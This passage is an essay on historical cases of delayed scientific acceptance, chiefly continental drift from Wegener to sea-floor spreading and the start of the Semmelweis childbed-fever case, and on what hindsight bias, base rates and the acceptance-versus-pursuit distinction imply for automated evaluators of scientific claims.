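# What historical cases of delayed scientific acceptance teach about machine judges of evidence

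## The question, and what a judge of evidence has to decide

Delayed acceptance in science happens when specialists reject a claim for years or decades and later agree that it was right. The best-known cases include continental drift, Ignaz Semmelweis's account of childbed fever, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, prions and quasicrystals. Specialists have also rejected many more claims that were wrong, most of which left little record. Could anyone have used the evidence available at the time to tell the correct claims from the wrong ones? Referees and funding bodies have always faced some version of this question, and so now do machine judges, which are automated systems that score, sort or rule on scientific claims or papers. A machine judge that always sided with the majority of specialists would usually be right, but it would have rejected every claim named above.

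### What a geologist could read in 1926

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart. His book appeared in English in 1924, and *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011) reprints its first chapter and many of the replies. A geologist who read Wegener's book in 1926 found in it the matching coastlines of Brazil and Africa, and fold mountains near Buenos Aires that lined up with folds in the Cape. Traces of ancient ice sheets in India, Australia, South Africa and South America would form one glaciated region if the continents were joined. Wegener also proposed two forces to move the continents, a push toward the equator from the Earth's rotation and a westward tidal drag. He dated the opening of the North Atlantic to the Quaternary, the most recent geological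 period.

The replies were just as mixed. Philip Lake objected in *Nature* in 1923 that the South African folds turn north before they reach the west coast, so they could not join those in Argentina. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued in 1924 that both of Wegener's forces were hopelessly weak. Participants in a British Association discussion agreed on almost nothing except that the North Atlantic could not be as young as Wegener claimed. John W. Evans thought Lake's criticism effective but still wrote that some leading features of the theory "cannot be lightly dismissed". *American Intransigence* (2007) reports that American geologists were also discussing drift extensively well before the 1926 New York symposium on it. That January, *Sliding Continents* in The Harvard Crimson joked about "the well-known sliding propensities of continents", a joke that relied on readers knowing the theory.

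Someone who knows how the debate ended reads these pages differently. Krill, a geology professor who calls his book a revisionist history, began it feeling that the rejection of drift was a scandal. He finds that the first four paragraphs of Wegener's first chapter agree reasonably well with modern plate tectonics and that the next five "contain many misunderstandings". This division is fair, but nothing in the text marked it for a reader in 1926. Lake and Jeffreys both argued against drift, but Lake's point about the Cape folds now looks like a quibble, while Jeffreys's point about the forces looks sound.

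Two terms help distinguish these readings. The "record at the time" means the data, arguments and objections available to a judge on a stated date. For continental drift in 1926, it includes Jeffreys's criticism but not the magnetic surveys of the sea floor that persuaded geologists in the 1960s. "Hindsight" means knowledge of how a dispute ended that a judge uses, openly or unknowingly, to assess the earlier evidence.

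### Four outcomes, and the lists that fill one of them

A heterodox claim contradicts what most specialists in the field believe at the time. It may be right or wrong. A crank claim is a wrong heterodox claim whose defenders still hold it without answering the decisive objections.

Half of the second definition depends on whether the person turns out to be wrong. A judge in 1926 could observe how Wegener treated objections, but whether he was wrong was still in dispute. His conduct did not look good to everybody, either. Lake had written in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* reprints that passage beside another critic's complaint that he searched the literature selectively. Wegener also kept his two forces after Jeffreys had attacked them. So a judge who relied on whether Wegener behaved like a crank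 might well have misclassified a correct claim.

A claim can be true or false, and scientists can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The dispute over continental drift includes an example of each, if we grant that the idea of sunken land bridges had critics as well as many supporters.

| | Widely accepted in the 1920s | Widely rejected in the 1920s |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Continents float in balance on denser rock | Continents have moved apart |
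| **Wrong** | Broad land bridges across the oceans sank to the sea floor | The North Atlantic opened in the Quaternary |

Popular writing about scientific rebels draws almost entirely on the top right cell. The blog Nintil has a useful list of such cases, from jet engines to mRNA vaccines, with the caveat that "eventually they succeeded, this is why we know about these cases". Such lists also use "rejected" for very different events. *Physical Review Letters* turned down the report of the first working laser for lack of scientific interest, a reason unrelated to whether the laser worked. Hans Krebs is listed for his work on how the liver makes urea, but he recalled that most scientists found his 1932 evidence convincing.

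The larger difficulty is that one cell gives no basis for comparison. Even if nearly all vindicated scientists were ridiculed, that does not make ridicule a good sign, because people whose claims were wrong may have been ridiculed just as often. Defenders of pseudoscience make this faulty inference so often that it has a name, the Galileo gambit. A usable test also has to count the cases in the bottom right cell, which people rarely collect.

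### Believing a claim and working on it

"Rejected" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that scientists didn't accept a claim or that they didn't pursue it. Accepting a claim means treating it as established and building on it, while pursuing it means judging it worth further work, whether or not anyone believes it yet. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in the 1970s, and *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives an account of why the two judgements follow different standards.

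Accepting a theory requires evidence that it is likely to be true, or at least that scientists may proceed as if it were. Pursuing one involves stating it precisely, applying it to new areas and deriving consequences to test, none of which requires belief. Analogy and rough resemblance are good reasons to start investigating a theory, though weak reasons to accept it. Scientists can also pursue incompatible theories at the same time, but they cannot establish both. Duerr and Fischer argue against treating pursuit as just acceptance with a lower standard, since a theory may have to show a kind of promise, such as unifying scattered facts, that would count for less as proof.

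Scientists have long worked on theories they did not accept. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) describes nineteenth-century chemists who spent their careers developing John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. In the dispute over continental drift, the Yale geologist Chester Longwell wrote in 1926 that the displacement hypothesis "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas". *Plate tectonics* (Oreskes, 2011) quotes this remark as a sign that the time was ripe for a new theory. Yet in his paper for the symposium volume, Longwell called the evidence so far "by no means convincing". The two statements are consistent, and a geologist who held both views in 1926 had arguably judged the evidence correctly. The Carnegie Institution of Washington had already acted on that kind of judgement in 1923, when it paid the South African geologist Alex du Toit to test Wegener's matches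 against the rocks of South America.

People still conflate the two questions. Cabrera argues that this happens on both sides of the current dispute over string theory, among critics who accuse its supporters of abandoning scientific method and among defenders who want to broaden the method to fit the theory. If a machine judge gives a single score labelled "quality" or "credibility", its users can't tell which of the two questions the score answers.

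### How much a feature should move a judge

Bayes' rule states how evidence ought to change a degree of belief. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of heterodox claims of a given kind that turn out right. The likelihood ratio is the share of right claims that have a feature divided by the share of wrong claims that have it.

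Suppose there are 510 heterodox claims, of which 10 are right and 500 are wrong. (These figures are invented; nobody has a reliable count.) The prior odds that a claim is right are 1 to 50. Suppose also that 6 of the right claims and 30 of the wrong ones correctly predicted some new observation. Those rates are 60 percent and 6 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the posterior odds are 10 to 50, or 1 to 5. Although correct predictions are ten times more common among right claims, a claim that made one is still probably wrong, because only 6 of the 36 claims that did so, or one in six, are right.

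Now suppose that 9 of the 10 right claims and 450 of the 500 wrong ones were ridiculed. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 50. A list of vindicated rebels leaves out the 450 wrong claims that were also ridiculed.

A second feature with a ratio of 10 would raise the odds from 1:5 to 2:1 if it was independent of the first. If the two features usually occur together, multiplying by both ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

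A one-in-six probability that a claim is correct is too low for acceptance on any ordinary standard, but it can be high enough to justify pursuing the claim. If a correct answer would be worth more than six times the cost of finding out, the expected benefit exceeds the cost, even though the work will usually fail. Duerr and Fischer favour this sort of cost-benefit reasoning but doubt that scientists can normally put numbers on it, so this calculation is best taken as a rough illustration of why the thresholds for acceptance and pursuit differ.

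### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

To estimate a likelihood ratio from history, somebody has to look back and decide what evidence each claim had in its favour. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how knowing the outcome affects that kind of judgement.

Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event. One passage described the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, listing advantages on both sides and stopping before the end. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes: British victory, Gurkha victory, and stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A "Before" group saw only the passage. Each of four "After" groups also saw a sentence stating a different outcome as fact, so three of them received a false ending.

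In one version of the experiment, students who had not read an ending gave British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Students gave Gurkha victory 21.3 percent without an ending and 38.4 percent if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Across four events and six runs of the design, students told an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Fischhoff also calculated a likelihood ratio of about 2, meaning that being told an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it. The increase was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is a problem for anyone judging vindicated heterodox claims, because they are surprising endings almost by definition.

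The outcome students were given also changed which facts they considered relevant. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won rated this among the most relevant facts, while readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave it much less weight. Knowing how the debate over Wegener's book ended can bias a historian in the same way when picking out its most telling evidence.

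The students may have been reasonable to revise their judgments after learning the outcome. If the British won, perhaps caution did matter. Fischhoff considered this, but found in two further experiments that students could not set the outcome aside when the task required it. In the second experiment, students saw an ending but had to answer as they would have without it, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than the Before group did. In the third, students had to guess the answers of others who had not seen the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points.

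The finding is famous, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, yet Fischhoff's original groups had only about 20 students each. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One from 2021 with 890 participants found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, while attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who switched from hindsight to foresight instructions lowered their average estimate for the true outcome from 58.85 to 49.22 percent. So people can sometimes correct their estimate when asked, but the drop does not show whether they also recover their earlier sense of which facts mattered.

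### A reader of every ending

Fischhoff's students learned the outcome of an event from one sentence. A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and that text includes textbooks, obituaries and Nobel lectures that report how scientific disputes ended. Fischhoff could choose events obscure enough that his students did not already know the outcome, but this is mostly impossible with famous scientific disputes and a current model. Telling the model to disregard everything after 1926 repeats the instruction from Fischhoff's second experiment, except that the model has far more to disregard than the students did.

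Restricting the documents does not solve the problem either. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing systems on past science, notes that a date limit controls what a model retrieves but not what it learned in training. A model working on a question set in 2020 may already have learned of a refutation from 2025. The protocol requires every question to rest on cited evidence from before the date limit, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

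A name's reputation can influence a model even when the model has no known outcome to recall. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), the language model Claude ranked candidate genes as targets for cancer drugs, under instructions to use only the data supplied. Hiding the gene names changed 16 percent of its top-20 picks. One gene with very strong data for a brain cancer ranked third when anonymous but ninth when named, behind genes already well known in that disease. The model followed clear data but drew on its training when the data were ambiguous. The evidence in disputes over heterodox claims is mostly ambiguous, so a model could score very well on Wegener and still have no skill at judging a claim that is unresolved.

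Hindsight affects some machine judges more than others. A text classifier learns from papers that people have labelled and assigns a category or score to new ones, so any hindsight in the labels carries over into its verdicts. A language model takes a claim with its evidence and writes a judgement with reasons, which may depend as much on memory as on the evidence. A proof checker tests whether every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from stated rules. Knowledge of later events cannot affect it, but it cannot judge empirical claims, such as whether continents move.

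## Continental drift, 1912 to 1967

Wegener's theory entered a field whose older theories were already failing. Most nineteenth-century geologists thought mountains formed as the Earth cooled and shrank. Eduard Suess of Vienna thought that parts of an ancient supercontinent had collapsed to form the ocean basins, while James Dwight Dana taught Americans that continents and oceans had always been where they are now. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, lists three findings that had undermined the shrinking Earth by the early twentieth century. Folded strata in the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of shortening, far more than cooling could produce. Radioactive minerals supplied the Earth with new heat. Gravity surveys showed that continents and mountains float on denser rock (isostasy). So a judge who rejected drift in the 1920s had no sound rival theory to adopt.

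### Fossils, ice and coal

Wegener's best argument against sunken land bridges was isostasy. Related land plants and reptiles had lived on both sides of the South Atlantic, and most palaeontologists concluded that dry land had once joined the two shores and later sank. But a continent-sized bridge of light rock could not sink into the dense ocean floor, just as an iceberg cannot sink in water. Wegener instead proposed that the continents themselves had once been side by side.

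Wegener's most detailed evidence came from past climates. He used glacial deposits from the Carboniferous and Permian periods, roughly 300 million years ago, to locate the South Pole. In the third German edition of his book, he then checked whether the other climate belts were where they should be relative to that pole (Wegener, 1922). The great coal beds of North America, Europe and China hold the remains of tropical swamps, and on his reassembled map they lie along a circle 90 degrees from the centre of the ice, where the equator should have been. Salt and gypsum, which form in dry climates, appear north of the coal and follow it southward over time, from Spitsbergen to the southern Alps. The same belts did not line up on a rival map by Damian Kreichgauer, which left the continents in their present places. Wegener's climate evidence is stronger than a list of resemblances because a single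 pole position had to fit the ice, coal and salt.

Scratches in the bedrock also show which way the ice moved. Krill (2009), in *Not Getting the Drift*, reproduces Alex du Toit's 1921 maps. Ice in South Africa had flowed south, away from the equator, and some of it had come from the northeast, where there is now ocean. Du Toit's reassembled southern continent placed every glaciated area, even India, south of 45°S, with the ice flowing roughly outward from a common centre.

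Students might never have seen this evidence. The Yale palaeontologist Charles Schuchert printed arrows for the Indian and Australian ice in his 1915 textbook but left them out of the 1924 version, although he cited du Toit's paper. Krill infers that Schuchert wanted to keep drift from distracting his readers, though this is a guess. A judge who relied on the 1924 version would have missed some of the best evidence.

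### Greenland and the missing force

Wegener dated the break-up of the continents using a tally of 20 specialists' opinions on when each land bridge had disappeared. The majority put the end of the South Atlantic connection in the Cretaceous, which is about right. The specialists disagreed about the North Atlantic, and Wegener settled on the Quaternary, which was his worst error.

Wegener then calculated the speed of drift by dividing distance by time. Sabine Island in northeast Greenland lies 1,070 kilometres from Bear Island, north of Norway. If the two had separated 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, they must have moved apart by 11 to 21 metres a year. According to Oreskes, plates move at average rates of 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so even Wegener's much slower South Atlantic estimate of 20 centimetres a year was too fast.

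Wegener thought that measurements confirmed the figure for Greenland's drift. The Danish explorer J. P. Koch had compared longitudes from 1823, 1870 and 1907 and found an apparent westward shift of 420 metres in the first interval and 1,190 metres in the second. All three expeditions had found longitude by observing the Moon, and at that latitude an error of one arcsecond in the Moon's position moves the result by more than 200 metres. Koch calculated his margins of error, 124 metres for the first two expeditions and 256 for his own, from how closely each expedition's readings agreed with one another, so the margins did not account for an error that shifted all the readings together. F. Burmeister objected in 1921 that the true error might be as large as the supposed movement. Wegener conceded this in theory but thought that Burmeister had gone too far, and he called for new measurements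 using radio time signals.

The new measurements also misled people for a while. *WEGENER THEORY*, a 1934 newspaper report, treated a Norwegian survey as proof of drift because it placed Sabine Island 615 metres west of its 1870 position. But Koch had already placed the island 1,190 metres west by 1907, so if both results were right, Greenland had since moved 575 metres back east. Danish surveyors compared longitudes from 1927 and 1936 and found no drift. Their director, Nørlund, whose remarks appear in *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland*, wrote that Wegener had overrated the accuracy of the old observations. A judge in 1926 could have reached that view from Burmeister's objection alone, and should have given the Greenland figures almost no weight for or against drift.

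The objection to Wegener's forces was harder to answer. The push toward the equator is at most a few millionths of a continent's weight. Jeffreys calculated that a tidal force strong enough to move the Americas and raise their mountains would stop the Earth's rotation within about a year. He added that earthquake waves show that the rock beneath the continents is stiff, so a tiny force could not push a continent through it, however long the force acted.

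### The New York symposium

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed drift in New York on 15 November 1926. The resulting volume, *Theory of continental drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and Chamberlin, 1928), contains 15 papers by 14 people. Going by their abstracts, seven of the 14 argued against Wegener. The other seven ranged from Wegener to J. W. Gregory of Glasgow, who preferred vertical movements but did not rule out drift. *American Intransigence* argues that the meeting mattered little compared with the printed volume, and that Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford gave drift its final blow in a pair of articles in 1932.

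Some of the objections were good. Chester Longwell of Yale showed that Australia fits rather neatly into the Arabian Sea, although nobody believed it had ever been there. This control test showed that unrelated coasts can match, so Longwell was right to treat matching coastlines as weak evidence. But he found no agreement between the rocks of Australia and those around the Arabian Sea, while Africa and South America matched in both outline and geology. His test therefore weakened the argument from coastlines alone, but not the argument from coastlines and rocks together. William Bowie, of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, raised a question Wegener could not answer, which was how an ocean floor too weak to resist a moving continent could hold up its own mountains.

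Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, moved the two Americas as one rigid block to fit them against Europe and Africa, and reported gaps of up to 1,500 miles. He also repeated Lake's claim that the mountains of Argentina and the Cape missed each other by 1,200 miles, although Krill points out that Schuchert's own globe showed no more than 350. His fossil argument was better, since he expected the two sides to share 50 to 75 percent of their marine species and found about 5 percent. But he also listed matches he could not deny, including glacial deposits, the *Glossopteris* flora, the small aquatic reptile *Mesosaurus* and great sheets of Triassic lava, and called them "striking similarities or identities".

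Other critics asked for more than the case for drift required. Willis argued that real movement would have broken up the coastlines by faulting, so their resemblance counted against drift. David White asked why the continents had not split in earlier eras. Van der Gracht, the Dutch oil geologist who edited the volume, answered White in the same book by suggesting that an older Atlantic had opened and closed before the present one, which geologists now accept. G. A. F. Molengraaff, also Dutch, described the Mid-Atlantic Ridge as the scar from which America had moved west and Africa east. Krill found no sign that this persuaded any opponent.

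### Du Toit's rocks and Holmes's currents

By 1931 drift had better evidence and a better mechanism. For his 1927 comparison of South America with South Africa, du Toit followed rock formations inland from each coast and recorded how their thickness, grain and fossils changed. Formations on facing sides of the Atlantic often resembled each other more closely than either resembled its continuation further inland. Land bridges could explain how animals had crossed the ocean, but not why sediments on two distant shores were alike. Du Toit had been looking for support for drift, so a critic could ask which comparisons he had left out, but other geologists could check his sections in the field.

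Arthur Holmes, a British pioneer of radioactive dating, proposed a new driving force in 1927 and published it in full in 1931. In his theory, radioactive heat builds up beneath a continent until hot rock slowly rises, spreads sideways and pulls the continent apart. An ocean opens in the gap, and the moving rock cools and sinks beneath the ocean deeps. Solid rock might be rigid under the sudden shock of an earthquake yet flow under stress that lasts for millions of years. The theory answered Jeffreys's two main objections because the currents supplied a large force and carried the continents along, so the continents did not have to plough through the ocean floor.

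But nobody had observed such currents. Holmes himself warned that ideas invented to fit the requirements would have no scientific value until independent evidence supported them. Krill reports that Schuchert, an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, would not publish the proposal. Wegener conceded in his last edition that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted by INCOIS).

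In their 1932 articles, Schuchert and Willis gave Americans an alternative to continental drift. They replaced the broad sunken continents with narrow strips of land that rose and later subsided, similar in form to the isthmus of Panama. Oreskes calls the idea plainly ad hoc, because the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain. The idea won wide acceptance even though it did not explain the directions of ice flow or du Toit's matching sediments.

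### One pole, two paths

The next evidence came from physicists studying magnetism in rocks. As lava cools, its iron minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and keep it. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and between them its downward tilt, *I*, depends on latitude, λ:

tan *I* = 2 tan λ

A lava flow whose magnetization tilts 49 degrees from horizontal formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees. The tilt gives the distance to the ancient magnetic pole and the compass direction of the magnetization gives the bearing, so together they fix the pole's position. Rocks of different ages from one continent give a series of pole positions, called a polar-wander curve.

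Comparing curves from two continents can show whether the pole moved or the continents did, which a single curve cannot. If the continents had stayed in place, rocks of the same age from Europe and North America would point to the same pole. By 1956 Keith Runcorn's group in Britain had found that the two curves had similar shapes but lay about 30 degrees of longitude apart, and that closing the Atlantic brought them roughly together. Until then, Runcorn had explained his results by a wandering pole. Patrick Blackett's group in London placed India well south of the equator when its great lava fields erupted, and results from Australia differed from the European ones even more than the North American results did.

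These results tested drift independently of fossils and coastlines, and they persuaded many British geophysicists. Most American geologists remained unconvinced. Heat or chemical change could have reset the magnetism of an old rock, and the method assumes that the magnetic pole, averaged over thousands of years, stays close to the pole of rotation. Both doubts were reasonable in 1956, but they weakened as more laboratories tested more rocks, because random resetting would scatter the results, not produce a consistent difference between those from different continents.

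### Stripes on the sea floor

The American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea around 1960 in a changed form. He proposed that hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, makes new sea floor there, and carries it away on both sides until it sinks at the ocean trenches, with the continents riding along passively. Meanwhile, survey ships had found stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the floor of the northeast Pacific, and nobody could explain them.

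Lawrence Morley of the Geological Survey of Canada saw that the two discoveries fitted together. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and a compass needle would then point south. If new floor forms at a ridge while the field keeps reversing, each strip of floor records the direction of the field when it formed. Strips magnetized in today's direction strengthen the field a ship measures, and the others weaken it. Morley sent this explanation to *Nature* early in 1963, and the journal replied that it had no room. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* also turned it down, and a referee said such speculation better suited cocktail parties than a serious journal. That September *Nature* published a paper by Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge that gave the same explanation.

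Morley relied on other people's maps, while Vine and Matthews had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean and had calculated what pattern its rocks should produce. That made their paper somewhat stronger, but it was not much of a reason to keep Morley's out of print. Even after Vine and Matthews published, most specialists doubted or ignored the idea for about two years.

A quantitative prediction changed minds. Geologists in California and Australia were dating lava flows on land to build a timetable of magnetic reversals. The distance of a stripe's edge from the ridge should equal the age of the reversal multiplied by the spreading rate. At 4.5 centimetres a year on each side, the edge marking a reversal 700,000 years ago should lie 31.5 kilometres from the ridge. Once that edge has been used to calculate the rate, the rate and the timetable together predict where every other edge should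 lie on both sides of the ridge.

In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson could match the magnetic stripes near Vancouver Island to the timetable of reversals only by letting the spreading rate vary. Then Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple reported evidence, from rocks near Jaramillo Creek in New Mexico, of a short, previously unknown reversal about 900,000 years ago. Once this reversal was added to the timetable, the stripes fitted a steady rate.

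The most persuasive profile came from the research ship *Eltanin*, which had crossed the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of the Lamont observatory near New York published it in December 1966. The pattern on one side of the ridge mirrored the other for hundreds of kilometres, and it matched the timetable from land, including the new reversal. Heirtzler had argued against the Vine–Matthews explanation only a year before. Lamont scientists also found the same sequence of reversals in cores of sediment, a record that depended on how fast mud had settled and not on spreading. Their colleague Lynn Sykes showed that earthquakes on the faults that offset the ridges slip in the direction Wilson had predicted, opposite to the one the visible offset suggests. By the spring of 1967 American geophysicists were presenting dozens of papers on sea-floor spreading.

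### Why acceptance took so long

Oreskes says the textbook explanation for the rejection of drift, that Wegener had no mechanism, is false, and points to Holmes and to earlier proposals by Reginald Daly and John Joly. The dates support her, since most geologists did not accept drift in the decades after Holmes supplied a workable mechanism. When they did accept it, in the late 1960s, they still disagreed about what drives the plates. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan described the plates in purely geometric terms, as rigid pieces rotating on a sphere.

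*About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2022) quotes at length a 2020 argument by Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja that accepted physics gave scientists a positive reason to think Wegener's theory impossible. Continents ploughing through solid rock would contradict that physics, which is a stronger objection than the lack of a known cause. The argument accounts well for the theory's rejection in the 1920s and explains why Hess's version fared better, but it doesn't explain why so few geologists took up Holmes's version, which avoided the same contradiction 30 years before Hess's.

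Oreskes's own explanation is that drift conflicted with the standards of American geologists. They prized the method of multiple working hypotheses, which required weighing several explanations against the evidence before favouring one, and they thought Wegener had started from his conclusion. They had also mapped gravity across the United States very successfully using a model of isostasy that seemed incompatible with drift. Drift also appeared to threaten their practice of using the present as a guide to the past. Longwell said that "we insist on testing this hypothesis with exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean discarding so much else.

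This fits what the Americans said better than what they did. Rollin Chamberlin, the son of the man who named the method, listed 18 objections to drift. The philosopher Ronald Giere concluded that Chamberlin was defending his father's theory of the Earth's origin more than the method. Two of the most damaging critics, Lake and Jeffreys, were British. In South Africa, where the evidence was nearest, a Royal Society discussion in 1923 ended in suspended judgement.

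Was the evidence simply insufficient? Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, tried to calculate the answer. They gave drift a prior probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. They judged the climate, fossil and rock evidence each nine times likelier if drift was true, and the matching coasts 2.25 times likelier. The lack of any observed movement counted against drift by a factor of nine, and the American gravity data by 2.25. Multiplying all this gives:

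(1/19) × 9 × 9 × 9 × 2.25 × (1/9) × (1/2.25) = 81/19

This gives drift a probability of 81 percent, from which Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting it in the 1930s was not rational. They add that small changes to the priors make little difference, but changes to the likelihoods matter a great deal. If narrow isthmuses explained the fossils as well as drift did, the probability falls to 32 percent. If the climate, fossil and rock evidence were each three times as likely under drift, instead of nine, it falls to 14 percent. Fano and Macchia also chose their numbers knowing that drift was later accepted, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that this pushed the numbers upward. The calculation shows where reasonable people could have differed in the 1930s, but not that the geologists who rejected drift were irrational.

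Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that evidence settled the matter even in the 1960s. He describes a centuries-old contest between a style of thought that assumes a stable Earth and one that assumes a changing Earth, and he credits the outcome largely to believers in change taking over university posts. He cites a survey of American geologists in which 22 percent had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 percent by 1977. Opposition did outlast the magnetic evidence. Jeffreys never accepted drift, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published 74 objections.

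This account does not explain why so many geologists changed their minds about drift in the decade after 1961, since evolution had made change respectable in biology by the late nineteenth century. Pellegrini also uses the survey inconsistently. In 2019 he wrote that recent converts and firm opponents were equally unaware of the new literature, and that those who knew it best had accepted drift before 1970. In 2022 he described converts and opponents as equally well versed in it. If the earlier description is correct, the survey supports a mixed explanation in which the best-informed geologists were persuaded by the evidence and many others followed their lead.

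In 2012, Šešelja and Weber had asked instead whether drift was worth pursuing. They concluded that by the 1920s it was, because it tied together problems from several fields and suggested further research, and that dismissing it as unworthy of work was a mistake. This seems to me to only partly explain the delay, since some people, including du Toit and Holmes, did pursue drift.

They lacked allies and, above all, data from the ocean floor. Those data came after the Second World War, when the US Navy paid for magnetic surveys for military reasons.

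### What a fair judge could have said

In 1926 a fair judge could have rejected Wegener's Quaternary date for the opening of the North Atlantic, his speeds for Greenland's drift and both of his proposed forces, and still have treated continental drift as an open question. Broad sunken land bridges conflicted with physics at least as much as drift did, and they explained less. The right verdict was that drift was unproved but well worth pursuing, and the obvious next tests were du Toit's fieldwork and radio measurements of longitude. Lake's 1922 review, *Wegener's Displacement Theory*, came close to this attitude when it opened with a warning that readers might be prejudiced against a moving continent or too easily won over by the problems it solved.

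By 1931 the judge should have raised its probability for continental drift, because du Toit had found a kind of match that land bridges could not explain and Holmes had removed the objection that movement was physically impossible. Any probability between 14 and 81 percent would have justified funding more research, but not teaching drift as established. The isthmuses proposed in 1932 deserved more suspicion than they received.

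The right verdict is hardest to determine for the late 1950s. A judge who trusted rock magnetism could reasonably have accepted that continents had moved, and one who didn't could have named the measurements that would settle the question. In 1963, a judge should have approved both Morley's paper and Vine and Matthews's paper for publication as proposals to test. By early 1967, the evidence from magnetic stripes on the sea floor, sediment cores and earthquakes agreed, and a judge could have accepted that continents move by centimetres a year while leaving open what drives them.

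## Semmelweis and Helicobacter pylori: two disputed causes of disease

Unlike geologists studying continental drift, doctors can sometimes test a suspected cause by removing it and counting how many patients still fall ill. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. In the 1980s and 1990s, Barry Marshall and others gave antibacterial drugs to people with stomach ulcers. The effects were very large in both cases, but many specialists still doubted the explanation.

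### Two clinics in one hospital

Childbed fever is an infection that enters through the womb or birth canal around the time of delivery and can spread through the blood. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and from October 1840 medical students trained only in the first and midwives only in the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients, usually for 24 hours at a time, so the day a woman arrived largely determined where she gave birth. The two groups of women were therefore probably much alike, although some avoided the first clinic because of its reputation.

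Semmelweis (2008), in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever*, a reprint of excerpts from his 1861 book, gives yearly counts of births and deaths. With his figures for 1849 added, they work out to these death rates:

| Year | First clinic (medical students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 15.8% | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
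| 1845 | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1849 (Semmelweis left in March) | 2.7% | 2.6% |

The true gap before 1847 was wider than this, because in bad months the first clinic sent its sick patients to the general hospital, which recorded their deaths as its own.

The best evidence that the students mattered comes from the 1830s, when both clinics trained both kinds of student. From 1834 to 1839 the death rate was 6.3 percent in each. From 1841 to 1846, with the students separated, it was 9.9 percent in the first clinic and 3.9 percent in the second. The figures for 1840 fit less well, because the gap was already wide (9.2 against 2.7 percent) although the separation began only in October. Semmelweis obtained most of the older figures while he was writing his book, so a judge in 1850 did not have this comparison.

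### Explanations that failed

Many doctors blamed childbed fever on a harmful state of the atmosphere that could settle over a whole district. But bad air could hardly have affected one clinic for years and not the other, or killed women in the hospital while the surrounding city had almost no cases. Hempel (2018) recounts this objection in a textbook chapter from 1966 that made Semmelweis famous among philosophers.

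That answer would not have satisfied everyone in the 1840s. Scholl points out in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (2012) that textbooks of the time allowed for atmospheric influences that did harm only under certain local conditions. Semmelweis therefore also compared the same month in different years. The first clinic's January death rate, for instance, was 3.2 percent in one year and 20.8 percent in another, so no season was reliably dangerous.

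He treated overcrowding similarly, using monthly births to measure how full the wards were. The busiest month was January 1846, with 336 births and a death rate of 13.4 percent. In 24 other months the first clinic had fewer births but a higher death rate. Later editors cut most of these tables as redundant, which made his reasoning look cruder than it was. Scholl notes that the argument still has a gap, because crowding might be equally harmful at any level above some threshold.

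Semmelweis also had women in the first clinic give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the second, but deaths did not fall to the second clinic's level. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital rarely fell ill. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who visited Semmelweis in 1847, reported a better test, in which the hospital had once exchanged the two clinics' wards and the high death rate moved with the first clinic. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates Wieger's 1849 article. If his report is accurate, the exchange ruled out the building, and the cause had to be something that moved with the staff and students.

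### Kolletschka's death

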